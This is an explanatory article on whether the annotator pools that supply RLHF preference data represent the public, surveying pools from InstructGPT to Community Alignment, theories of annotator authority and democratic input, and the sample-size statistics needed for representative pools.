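# Representativeness of annotator pools for preference data used to train AI

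## What is preference data, and who supplies it?

Preference data records which of several answers people find better. An annotator, sometimes called a rater or labeller, reads a request to a language model (the prompt), compares two or more possible answers and marks the one they prefer. Developers have trained chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini partly on these judgements, because much of what people want from a chatbot, like the right tone or a sensible refusal, is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a rule. All the annotators behind one dataset make up its annotator pool.

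An annotator pool is representative when it matches a target population, such as a country's adults or a product's users, on stated characteristics. Few of the pools whose make-up is public come close. Their developers mostly picked people who were easy to reach and did careful work, then released the resulting models to a much broader public.

### From one judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One answer bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and gives the user permission to rest. Neither answer is wrong, so an annotator's choice depends on whether they prefer briskness or comfort. The dataset keeps the prompt, the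 chosen answer and the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses many such choices to train a language model. Developers start with a model that can already follow instructions. They fit a reward model to these choices. This is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. Then they have the language model answer many prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

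That last stage needs no annotators. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later chatbots. OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 training prompts, then ran the final stage on about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model predicts the annotators' preferences for answers that none of them has seen.

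The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. In words: every answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is A's strength divided by the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score r gives

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

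where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 means about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the quantity to minimise is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer already leads and large when it trails.

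The formula includes a score for each answer but no term for the annotator. If 73 out of 100 annotators pick the warm reply to the panicking speaker, its best-fitting lead is about 1. The lead is the same whether all 100 annotators waver, each choosing warmth 73 per cent of the time, or 73 firmly prefer warmth and 27 firmly prefer briskness, so the formula can't distinguish a settled minority from noise. The make-up of the pool also affects what the model learns. If 73 annotators had preferred the brisk reply instead, the lead would have changed sign, and training would have pushed the model towards that reply for everyone.

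Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. DPO trains the language model without a reward model, making the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable than under a frozen copy of the starting model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with a multiple of the change in an answer's log-probability, so it depends just as much on the annotator pool.

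### The early pools

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked model answers by quality, and the researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers' own labels on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded on a seven-point scale, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The researchers set soft cut-offs at 75 per cent agreement on flagging and on ranking, and at 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but used their judgement to make the final choice. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they asked about cultural groups because they could not, for legal reasons, hire contractors on demographic criteria. Any plan for demographic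 quotas may face the same obstacle when the annotators are hired staff.

An agreement threshold can remove candidates who misread the task, but on prompts about taste or morals it can also remove people whose views differ from those of OpenAI's staff. The agreement rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The selected annotators agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, lower than the 77.3 per cent among a separate set whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without screening. This counts against assuming that the screen produced a uniform group.

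Demographic information is available only for the 19 of these people who answered a voluntary survey. Of those, 22 per cent gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 per cent as Bangladeshi and 17 per cent as American, or roughly four, four and three people. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Each annotator ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which yielded 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The number of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to the number of annotators. For most comparisons, OpenAI saved money by collecting only one contractor's judgment, so most of the data does not show whether a second person would have disagreed.

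Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their results held for people outside the training pool. The unscreened annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators did. The researchers also split the training annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent, against 72.4 per cent for annotators whose judgements were in the training data. So the model had not simply memorised the quirks of a few individuals. But all of these people came through the same two vendors, so the tests don't show whether the results hold for retired people, or for people who would never take piecework online. The researchers call the group "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the model or be affected by it. They kept it small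 because it was easier to stay in close daily contact with a few full-time contractors.

The preferences of OpenAI's researchers and customers counted alongside those of the annotators. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled borderline cases in a shared chat room. Most of the prompts came from customers, who had got access through a waiting list whose first members were OpenAI employees.

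According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic invited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to supply preference data. Roughly 20 of them supplied about 80 per cent of the data. Anthropic kept the prolific workers whose conversations with the model were varied and sophisticated, and added freelancers from Upwork to form a core group of around 30. A second, looser group did mostly adversarial work, trying to provoke the model into harmful answers and choosing the more harmful of two responses.

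Anthropic did not screen annotators for agreement and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that diversity and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter control. When its researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the two matched about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers described as poor; chance would give 50 per cent. This approach lets more genuine disagreement into the data than OpenAI's did, but also more carelessness. However, some twenty people did four fifths of the work, so the crowd was effectively small.

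The Anthropic data contains about 162,000 comparisons, and two decisions helped shape whose views it represents. The researchers tried Mechanical Turk's international workforce but kept the pool American because the international work seemed considerably lower in quality, a judgment based on spot-checks rather than a systematic study. They also discarded every comparison in which the annotator marked only the weakest degree of preference, which removed cases where annotators saw little difference between the answers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training, reports that the pool was 68 per cent White, about 80 per cent aged 45 or younger and more than 70 per cent university-educated.

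OpenAssistant, an open-source project, used volunteers instead of hired annotators. More than 13,000 people took part, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). What is known about them comes from a survey announced on the project's Discord server, which had received 270 responses by the time *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) was written, or about one for every fifty volunteers. Respondents overwhelmingly identified as male, but their education, motives and knowledge of AI varied widely. The project's researchers warn that the survey reached only Discord users and that the most active contributors were the most likely to reply. Although the pool was over three hundred times the size of OpenAI's, it was still a convenience sample, made up of whoever chose to take part.

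### Pools recruited for breadth

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) focused on who supplies the preferences in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for finding paid research participants. Each person completed a survey on their background and values, then talked to language models about topics they chose, some of them deliberately controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Any two of these ratings imply a preference, and the gap between them suggests how strong it is. Participants received no guidelines on what a good answer looks like. Each rating is linked to the participant's survey by a pseudonymous identifier, so other researchers can see which kinds of people preferred what.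 Many earlier datasets lack this link, and without it nobody can check the data for imbalance or reweight it.

For two parts of the pool, the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could supply samples matched to simplified census figures on age, ethnicity and gender. Kirk and colleagues recruited about 300 people in each country, and they give 300 as the minimum sample size for a statistical guarantee of representativeness. The finished samples still deviated from recent census data, and the researchers could only partly correct this. Matching on three traits also leaves all others to chance, including education, income and politics.

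Kirk and colleagues had a more modest aim for countries other than Britain and America. Prolific's workers in those countries live mostly in Europe and North America, so the team ran 33 country studies with quotas that gave each world region similar weight, and balanced the sexes within each country where they could. The studies averaged just under thirty people per country, which is enough to make the pool diverse, meaning it contains many kinds of people, but not representative of any of those countries. The whole dataset still skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. Kirk and colleagues later used the ratings in experiments on how the choice of sample changes which model ranks highest.

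The largest open effort so far is Meta's Community Alignment, released in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026). It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, about 65 per person. The samples are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, and the annotators worked in several languages. For more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so disagreement is visible, unlike in most of the InstructGPT data. The researchers also varied the values expressed in the answers.

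The annotators who made Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons are balanced on three traits in five countries. That goes well beyond what OpenAI or Anthropic attempted in 2022, but it is still some way from a representative sample of the world's chatbot users. The same publication also contains a survey of 15,000 people whom the polling company YouGov recruited to be nationally representative, with education and region among the matched traits. Those people answered a separate questionnaire, and their answers are not part of the comparison data.

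A simple cap on how much each person contributes can stop a few busy workers from dominating a dataset. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a smaller recent dataset about what an AI assistant should reveal about people's private affairs, recruited 599 annotators on Prolific from more than 20 countries and allowed each of them a single submission of six items. Such a cap means that every annotator is new to the task, which may be why *PrivacyAlign* gave them some help. After annotators chose the answer they preferred and explained why, they saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers and could change their choice.

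### What laboratories disclose, and what has displaced the annotator

PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets, so we can't infer from their annotators whose preferences were used to train the leading commercial models. Less is documented about the annotators for more important models. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families, up to August 2025, partly to find out how developers hired, selected and prepared their annotators.

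OpenAI described its annotators for InstructGPT, but for GPT-4 in 2023 through GPT-5 in 2025, Chalkidis found no further information about them, not even how many there were, where they lived or how the company screened them. According to Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, the company works with platforms that engage and manage data workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred outputs. The documents don't give the number of workers or their demographics. In its report on the first Gemini model, Google mentions considering diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity "for certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but it is unclear whether these included collecting preference data.

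The evidence for 2026 is indirect. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, but he still lists "who is completing the data?" as an open question in the field. He adds that outsiders cannot check whether a finished model behaves as its annotators' instructions intended, because companies carry out RLHF in private.

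Developers can choose to disclose how they recruit annotators. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes its recruitment in some detail. The project used members of its own consortium and outside annotators, whom it recruited through a contractor after a competitive tender. Everyone rated and ranked 100 trial items that experts had already labelled, and only people whose agreement with the experts met the project's threshold went on to the real work. OpenAI applied much the same filter in 2022, and in both cases it is unclear what the filter excludes.

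Laboratories also rely less on ordinary annotators than they used to. One replacement is AI feedback, in which a language model compares the answers in place of a person. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" was the first well-documented case at scale. The company wrote a list of principles, and a model judged which of two answers fitted them better. AI feedback is appealing largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one AI judgement costs less than a cent.

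Another replacement is the automatically checkable reward. When a program can test whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs as it should, nobody needs to say which solution they prefer. Developers have since used rubrics to extend the idea to prompts without a single right answer. A language model typically drafts a list of criteria for each prompt, such as naming exactly five artefacts from five different cultures, and an AI judge checks whether the reply meets each one.

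The human work that remains has become more specialised. Lambert describes buyers booking mathematics and coding annotators weeks in advance, and says much of the current demand is for writing prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. This work requires experts, whom laboratories choose for their knowledge rather than for how well they represent the public.

Chalkidis found no figure for the volume of human preference data behind GPT-4 and its successors, Claude from its second version onwards, or Gemini, so outsiders cannot work out what share of it AI feedback has replaced. Lambert thinks AI feedback has not replaced all of it. He reports that academic studies get comparable results from artificial preference data, but that the industry still treats human preference data as a competitive advantage. He gives a contract of around $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a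 smaller purchase.

He also offers the rule of thumb that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback is consistent but has a lot of bias. Human judgements may, however, lack the systematic habits of an AI judge, such as favouring its own style, and still be a badly biased estimate of what a population wants if they come from thirty Americans who have time for piecework.

Replacing human preference labels with checkable rewards reduces the problem for some tasks, because a pool need not represent anybody to establish that a proof is valid. Checkable rewards do not cover tone, style, or what a model should say on contested subjects, and these are the matters on which populations differ. AI feedback does not remove the problem there either, since somebody has to write the principles that the AI judge applies. Ziems and colleagues note that even with human annotators, a client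 or project manager often chooses which values to put first, and they see AI judges as moving such decisions further towards central authorities. Anthropic has experimented with letting outside groups draft principles, but the company usually writes them.

Almost none of these pools were sized by calculating how many people would be representative. OpenAI's pool was limited by how many people its researchers could keep in conversation with, and OpenAssistant's by how many people volunteered. PRISM is the exception, with a minimum of 300 people for each census-matched sample, but this applied to only two countries and three traits. Lambert lists the general question as unresolved: "What is a minimum number of people required to suitably represent a given population?"

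## Does an annotator pool need to represent the public?

Whether an annotator pool should represent the public depends on what the developer wants from it. Annotators don't need to be a cross-section of the population to apply company policy or catch wrong medication doses. A cross-section matters when the developer wants to find out what the public considers offensive, or to claim that the public had a say in how a chatbot behaves.

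*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sorts these purposes into three models of the annotator's job. In the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who cannot judge tens of thousands of answers themselves. In this model, a good annotator chooses what the designers would have chosen, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they later disagree with.

On the evidence model, annotators know something that the designers do not, so it would be irrational for the designers to ignore them. They may know whether a statement is true, which usually takes some expertise. They may also be evidence of what a community thinks, and anyone who belongs to the community can provide that.

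On the authority model, annotators' judgements count because of who the annotators are. A panel with authority gives the designers a reason to act even if they still think the panel is mistaken. A doctor who warns that a dose is too high, by contrast, gives them a reason to believe that it is, and they then decide what to do. Coyne does not think a lone annotator has the panel's kind of authority. A group might have it, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer has agreed, at least implicitly, to be bound by it.

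| Model | Whom to recruit | A question that fits | Is agreement a sign of quality? | Must the pool be representative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Yes, especially agreement with the designers | No |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this true? | Yes, among annotators | No |
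| Evidence about community views | A cross-section, or good judges of what others think | Would most people find this offensive? | No | Usually |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | No | Yes |

Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators call an answer offensive and 40 do not. On the extension model, the designers' opinion is the right answer, so the split means many annotators have misread it and need clearer instructions. If offensiveness were a plain fact, the split would suggest that the question is hard or the annotators are weak, though the majority would still be more likely to be right as long as each annotator is right more often than not. If the judgments are evidence about the community, the split is the result to report, and recording only "offensive" would discard the dissent. On the authority model, the split is a divided vote, and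 somebody has to justify a rule for settling it. Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point, since people who lose one vote have more reason to accept the result if they can win others.

### Representative pools and diverse pools

A pool can be a fair sample of the population and still lack people whose knowledge matters. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random pool of 300 will contain about three of its members, and has a one in twenty chance of containing none. A random pool of 40, about the size of the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would contain none about two times in three.

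These gaps matter most when the question is whether an answer could do harm. Coyne draws here on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. Often only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A wheelchair user, for instance, may see that a chatbot's evacuation plan would leave them stranded. One such annotator can reveal the problem, while adding a hundred more people who can climb stairs would help little. A pool for finding harms should therefore include many kinds of people and overrepresent small groups. The developer should also avoid deciding by majority vote, because the warning would be outvoted however diverse the pool was.

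Over-recruiting small groups distorts an estimate of what the community as a whole thinks. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, and 90 per cent of its members find a word offensive, against 10 per cent of everyone else. The true figure for the whole population is just under 11 per cent. If the developer raises the group's share of the pool to 20 per cent, the pool's figure is 26 per cent. Recruiting each group in proportion to its size avoids this error, and so does reweighting the answers afterwards.

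Coyne mentions that some people may be unusually good at telling what their community thinks, so a handful of them could replace a representative sample. But the developer would first have to find these people, and the obvious way to test them is to compare their guesses with the results of a representative survey.

### Four tasks

No fact determines whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne thinks the public has no standing to decide it either, because the product belongs to the company. The designers can pick a tone and hire annotators who reproduce it. If they also want to know what customers like, the annotators provide evidence of that too, but the pool should then match the customers rather than the country's population.

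Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a factual question. The chatbot's designers have no special knowledge of doses, so the annotators should be people with that knowledge, such as pharmacists. A representative pool would judge the dose less accurately, because most adults do not know it and may share the same mistaken guess.

Offensiveness is different because, for Coyne, a community's own standards determine it. An example is whether a chatbot should reproduce offensive words from popular music. For such questions, the pool should match the community, and the developer should keep the percentage who object instead of reducing it to a yes or no. This is the clearest case for a representative pool, but the developer still has to say which community it means, since fans of the music and U.S. adults as a whole may well disagree.

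The last task is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Joe Biden won, and no panel has the authority to change that. Coyne treats whether to answer as a separate question, on which developers should seek binding input from the public. The example is awkward for the authority model because a representative panel might vote for silence about a well-established fact, and the developer would then have a good reason to overrule it. The model better fits questions that facts can't settle and on which reasonable people disagree, such as whether a chatbot should offer an opinion on abortion.

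An instruction to choose the more helpful answer can combine several of these tasks, since one answer may give the right dose while the other has the better tone. Coyne therefore recommends annotating each quality separately, with its own pool and instructions. This costs more, and somebody must still decide how much each quality should count when they conflict. The designers would have to choose among the three models again for that decision.

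### Combinations that defeat themselves

A developer might recruit a representative pool and then remove the people who often disagree with the designers. Coyne calls this mixture of authority and extension flatly inconsistent, because the pool's authority depends on its independence from the designers. The damage may not show up in the demographic figures. Suppose 300 of 1,000 recruits hold a minority view, and a test of agreement with the designers removes 200 of them but only 70 of the other 700. The minority's share of the pool falls from 30 per cent to about 14 per cent. If the developer then fills the gaps with people of the same age, sex and ethnicity who pass the test, the pool will match the census as well as it did before.

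The reasoning behind the early commercial pools was less confused. InstructGPT's screening fits the extension model, and OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the system to their own preferences. Coyne says Anthropic's 2022 pool fits the evidence model, because the company let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but adds that Anthropic diluted their judgement by discussing hard cases with them on Slack.

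Coyne also faults OpenAI for asking applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, because this treats annotators as independent sources of knowledge. That criticism seems too strong, since Coyne allows that extension and evidence can combine when the designers themselves aim to track some outside standard. OpenAI may simply have wanted annotators who could spot insults its researchers would miss.

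Vague instructions cause a related problem. OpenAI told annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves them to guess whether to apply company policy, their own opinion or the public's. The resulting dataset may contain some of each. Coyne conjectures that this partly explains why annotators agree so little, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect judgements.

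Evidence and authority are easier to combine. The philosopher David Estlund, whom Coyne cites, compares political representatives to a jury. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

### The case for authority

The idea that a random sample can hold authority over everyone else comes from a wider argument for government by lottery. In *Against Elections* (2014), the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed choosing political officials by lot, arguing that elected governments neither respond to citizens nor govern well. *The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures* (Guerrero, 2021) argues that this is because voters know too little about most issues to judge their representatives' work. Voters therefore cannot hold representatives to account, and powerful interests capture them instead. Members chosen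 by lottery have no campaigns to finance and can spend their time studying one issue.

Part of Guerrero's argument applies to annotators. Nobody can buy a place in a random draw, and a developer that draws at random cannot favour people who share its views. But Guerrero's legislators do far more than annotators. He imagines thirty bodies of 300 people, each body responsible for one area such as health or trade. Members serve for three years, at perhaps $500,000 a year. They set their own agenda, hear experts, consult the public, argue with one another, draft laws and vote on them. An annotator typically receives a prompt and a few answers from the developer and judges the answers alone. Guerrero's argument therefore supports a randomly chosen assembly that writes a chatbot's rules much more strongly than a randomly chosen pool that ranks its answers.

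An annotator pool also does not offer people who are not picked the reassurance that a political lottery can. In *Lottocracy*, a review of Guerrero's 2024 book of the same name, Greene (2026) reports Guerrero's reply to the complaint that citizens would lose their say: each would have roughly a 12 per cent chance of serving in their lifetime. The chance of being picked for one pool of 300 annotators in a country with 250 million adults is about one in 830,000. Greene objects even to lottery-chosen legislatures, because elections let people register discontent and give opponents of current policy somewhere to organise. The same objection applies to annotator pools, since people who dislike how a chatbot behaves cannot vote its annotators out.

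Another argument for public input starts from moral disagreement. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) observe in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that reasonable people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and that nobody can prove one set of rules correct. A proof would justify imposing the rules on everyone. Without one, people might still have reason to accept rules they helped choose.

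Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising version of this argument is about coercion. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, it stops its user from doing something they want to do, and whoever chose the rule is responsible. Defenders of democratic control then have to show that such a refusal can be coercive, that the coercion would otherwise be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts could not. Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with each of these claims.

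The most important difficulty is that users may have alternatives. Someone who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy the meat in person, is no more coerced than a shopper at a vegan supermarket. The case for public authority is therefore stronger when one system has become the standard way of doing something, or when every available system refuses the same requests. Even then, more competition might solve the problem without a public panel.

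Relying on experts may also have a justification of its own. One proposal is to weight each moral theory by its plausibility, score the options under each theory, and choose the option with the highest weighted total. Steingrüber and Baum consider this a possible alternative to democratic justification. But people can still disagree about the weights, and those who would have chosen different ones still had no say.

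Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that developers owe affected people a hearing even if it does not improve the result, because hearing people is part of treating them as equals. They cite a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. Explaining the algorithm did not make it seem fairer, but letting participants discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participants may just have realised that the original division was hard to improve. Either way, the participants took part themselves, whereas a representative pool hears only a few hundred people and everyone else is represented by annotators who resemble them.

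### Objections

Coyne admits that only the designers consent to a pool's authority and that nobody elects its members. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) treat this as a serious failing. They argue that a decision with wide effects should be made by a procedure that everyone affected has at least some reason to accept, and that RLHF does not meet even this low standard. Annotators do not know what general policy their choices will produce, and someone who believes public deliberation should settle such matters has no reason to defer to the result.

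Steingrüber and Baum reply that this confuses a technique with a political procedure. RLHF is a way to put norms into a language model, and the public could decide democratically which norms those should be. This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF can never be part of a democratic process, but it gives no authority to a pool that a company has recruited without such a decision. They also point out that every democratic procedure relies on assumptions, such as the equality of votes, that some of the people affected may reject. Since this is also true of ordinary elections, it does not count against annotators in particular.

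Designers also control the prompts, the values that annotators judge and the rule for combining the judgements. Coyne replies that organisations can bind themselves, as governments do when they create independent agencies, so designers could set up the process and then stand back. But an agency usually has legal backing, whereas a developer can discard the panel's data if it dislikes the outcome, so the panel is only advisory.

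The record so far supports the sceptics. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI laboratories, found a piecemeal approach that gave participants no power to make decisions. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design procedures for public input. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed the results and encouraged other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that the major companies have explored democratic control of alignment without meaningfully adopting it, and that they have little incentive to give up control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes extending collective input beyond supplying data, to a system's objectives and design. This would partly answer the objection, but annotation would then be only a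 small part of public control.

Companies have rights over their products too. According to Coyne, they have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech, when a chatbot's output appears under their name. These interests matter a great deal for questions of style and less for decisions that affect the wider public.

Handing decisions to a panel may also make it less clear who is responsible for harm. On the extension model, the developer is clearly responsible for any harm the chatbot does, but on the authority model it can argue that it had good reason not to overrule the public's representatives. Coyne warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a company advertises its annotators' independent judgement while quietly keeping control. The developer still recruits the pool, writes the questions and releases the product, so it should keep most of its responsibility even if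 the panel is truly independent.

*Against "Democratizing AI"* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the broader call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that such participation meets no real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, consumes resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates moral blind spots of its own, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. For annotators, this argument is strong wherever lawmakers have acted, since a legislature that voters can remove has a better claim to regulate chatbots than 300 paid annotators do. It is weaker on the many details that no law is likely to cover, such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion, where the usual alternative to a public panel is the company's own staff.

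Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, go further, calling eight common sceptical arguments misconceptions, though they accept that democratisation may have drawbacks. Steingrüber and Baum take a middle position, favouring a combination of expert judgement and public input on selected questions, at least for some applications, with safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems that all follow the same norms.

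A developer can have good reason to recruit a representative pool even if the pool has no authority. To take public opinion on a contested subject into account, the developer first has to know what that opinion is, and the annotators' answers only need to be good evidence of it.

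## How many people does a representative pool need?

A random sample of 300 people is enough to estimate a whole country's opinion to within about six percentage points. Estimating each minority's opinion as precisely takes thousands of people, unless the developer recruits extra people from small groups. Collecting more judgements from each person can only partly make up for a small pool.

### The margin of error

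Suppose a developer wants to know what share p of a country's adults prefer the warm reply to the panicking speaker. The developer asks n adults, drawn so that everyone has the same chance of selection, and counts 1 for each person who prefers warmth and 0 for everyone else. A single answer has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of n independent answers has a variance n times smaller, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the sample's share and the true one. Once n is more than a few dozen, the possible results roughly follow a bell curve, and 95 per cent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. So

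95% margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest for an even split, where it equals 0.98/√n. For 300 people that is 5.7 points, so about 95 out of 100 such samples would fall within 5.7 points of the true figure. If only 10 per cent of the country preferred warmth, the margin would be 3.4 points. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. A one-point margin takes about 9,600 people. Very large panels may also create other problems.

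The formula has no term for the size of the population. A sample is slightly more precise when nobody can enter it twice, and multiplying the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the population, corrects for this. For 300 people from a town of 10,000, the correction reduces the margin from 5.7 points to 5.6. For 300 people from a country with 250 million adults, the reduction is negligible. A sample of 300 is therefore about as precise for the United States as for Iceland. But a developer who wants a separate estimate for each of 50 countries needs 300 people in each, or 15,000 in all.

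| People in the pool | Margin for an even split | Expected members of a 10% group | Margin within that group | Chance that a 1% group is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15.5 points | 4 | Too few to estimate | 67% |
| 145 | 8.1 points | 14 or 15 | About 26 points | 23% |
| 300 | 5.7 points | 30 | About 18 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 100 | About 10 points | Under 0.01% |

Sometimes the developer only needs to know which answer most people prefer. If 55 per cent of the population prefers warmth, a random pool of 40 will have a majority for briskness about one time in five, and a tie about one time in ten. A pool of 300 picks the wrong side about 4 per cent of the time, and a pool of 1,000 less than one time in a thousand. If the population splits 51 to 49, a pool of 1,000 picks the wrong side about a quarter of the time, but the mistake matters less because almost as many people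 prefer briskness as warmth.

These figures measure only random sampling error. They leave out bias from self-selection, which may not shrink as the pool grows. None of the annotator pools described so far was a true random sample of a population, so their real errors are probably larger than the formula suggests.

### Small groups

A pool of 300 people contains about 30 members of a 10 per cent minority, and the margin of error for those 30 is about 18 percentage points. If 18 of the 30 (60 per cent) prefer an answer, the true share among the minority could plausibly be from 42 to 78 per cent, so the developer cannot tell whether most of the group prefers it. Comparing the minority with everyone else is harder because both estimates are uncertain, and the difference has to exceed about 19 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

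Reducing the minority's margin of error to 5.7 points takes 300 of its members, which means a pool of 3,000 if recruitment is random. A cheaper way is to recruit 300 people from the minority and 300 from the rest of the population, then weight their answers to match each group's share of the population. This pool of 600 estimates the minority's opinion to within 5.7 points and the whole country's to within about 5.1. A random pool of 600 would have a smaller margin for the country, 4 points, but would measure the minority's opinion much less precisely.

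Groups also shrink quickly when categories are combined. If half of the minority are women and a third of those women are under 35, a random pool of 300 will contain about five young women from the minority. No realistic pool can give a separate estimate for every combination of age, sex, ethnicity, religion and region, so the developer has to decide which groups matter most before recruiting.

A random pool may include nobody from a very small group. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the population, each randomly chosen person has a 0.99 chance of being outside it, so the chance that all n people are outside it is 0.99 to the power n. The last column of the table is based on this calculation. Quotas can guarantee that the group is included, but one or two members cannot show how opinion divides within it.

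### Many judgements from few people

If forty people each make 1,000 comparisons, the resulting 40,000 judgements still reflect only forty people's preferences. A person who likes warm replies will keep choosing them, and after a while that person's choices add little information about anybody else.

The within-person correlation, r, measures how much one person's judgements repeat each other. It is the share of the variation in judgements that comes from differences between people. It ranges from 0, where one person's judgements vary as much as a crowd's, to 1, where each person always gives the same verdict and asking them again adds no information.

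Suppose each of n people makes m judgements, and one judgement has variance σ². The variance of a person's total is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each rσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average, and averaging over n people divides it by n again:

variance of the overall average = σ² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / (nm).

If all nm judgements were independent, the variance would be σ²/(nm). Collecting several judgements from each annotator therefore multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, which statisticians call the design effect. Leslie Kish proposed the measure in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to collections with several texts by the same writer, a case similar to several judgements by the same annotator. Dividing the number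 of judgements by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgements that would give the same precision.

For example, a dataset might have 40,000 judgements and a correlation (r) of 0.05 between judgements by the same person. If 40 people make 1,000 judgements each, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or 50.95, and the effective sample size is about 785. If 1,000 people make 40 judgements each, the design effect is 2.95 and the effective sample size is about 13,560, which is about 17 times as large.

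The smaller pool cannot match the larger one by making more judgements per person. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches n/r, which is 800 for 40 people. They have almost reached that limit after 1,000 judgements each, and another million between them would add the equivalent of fewer than 15 independent judgements. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same kind of limit when language models rated an item repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings from a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

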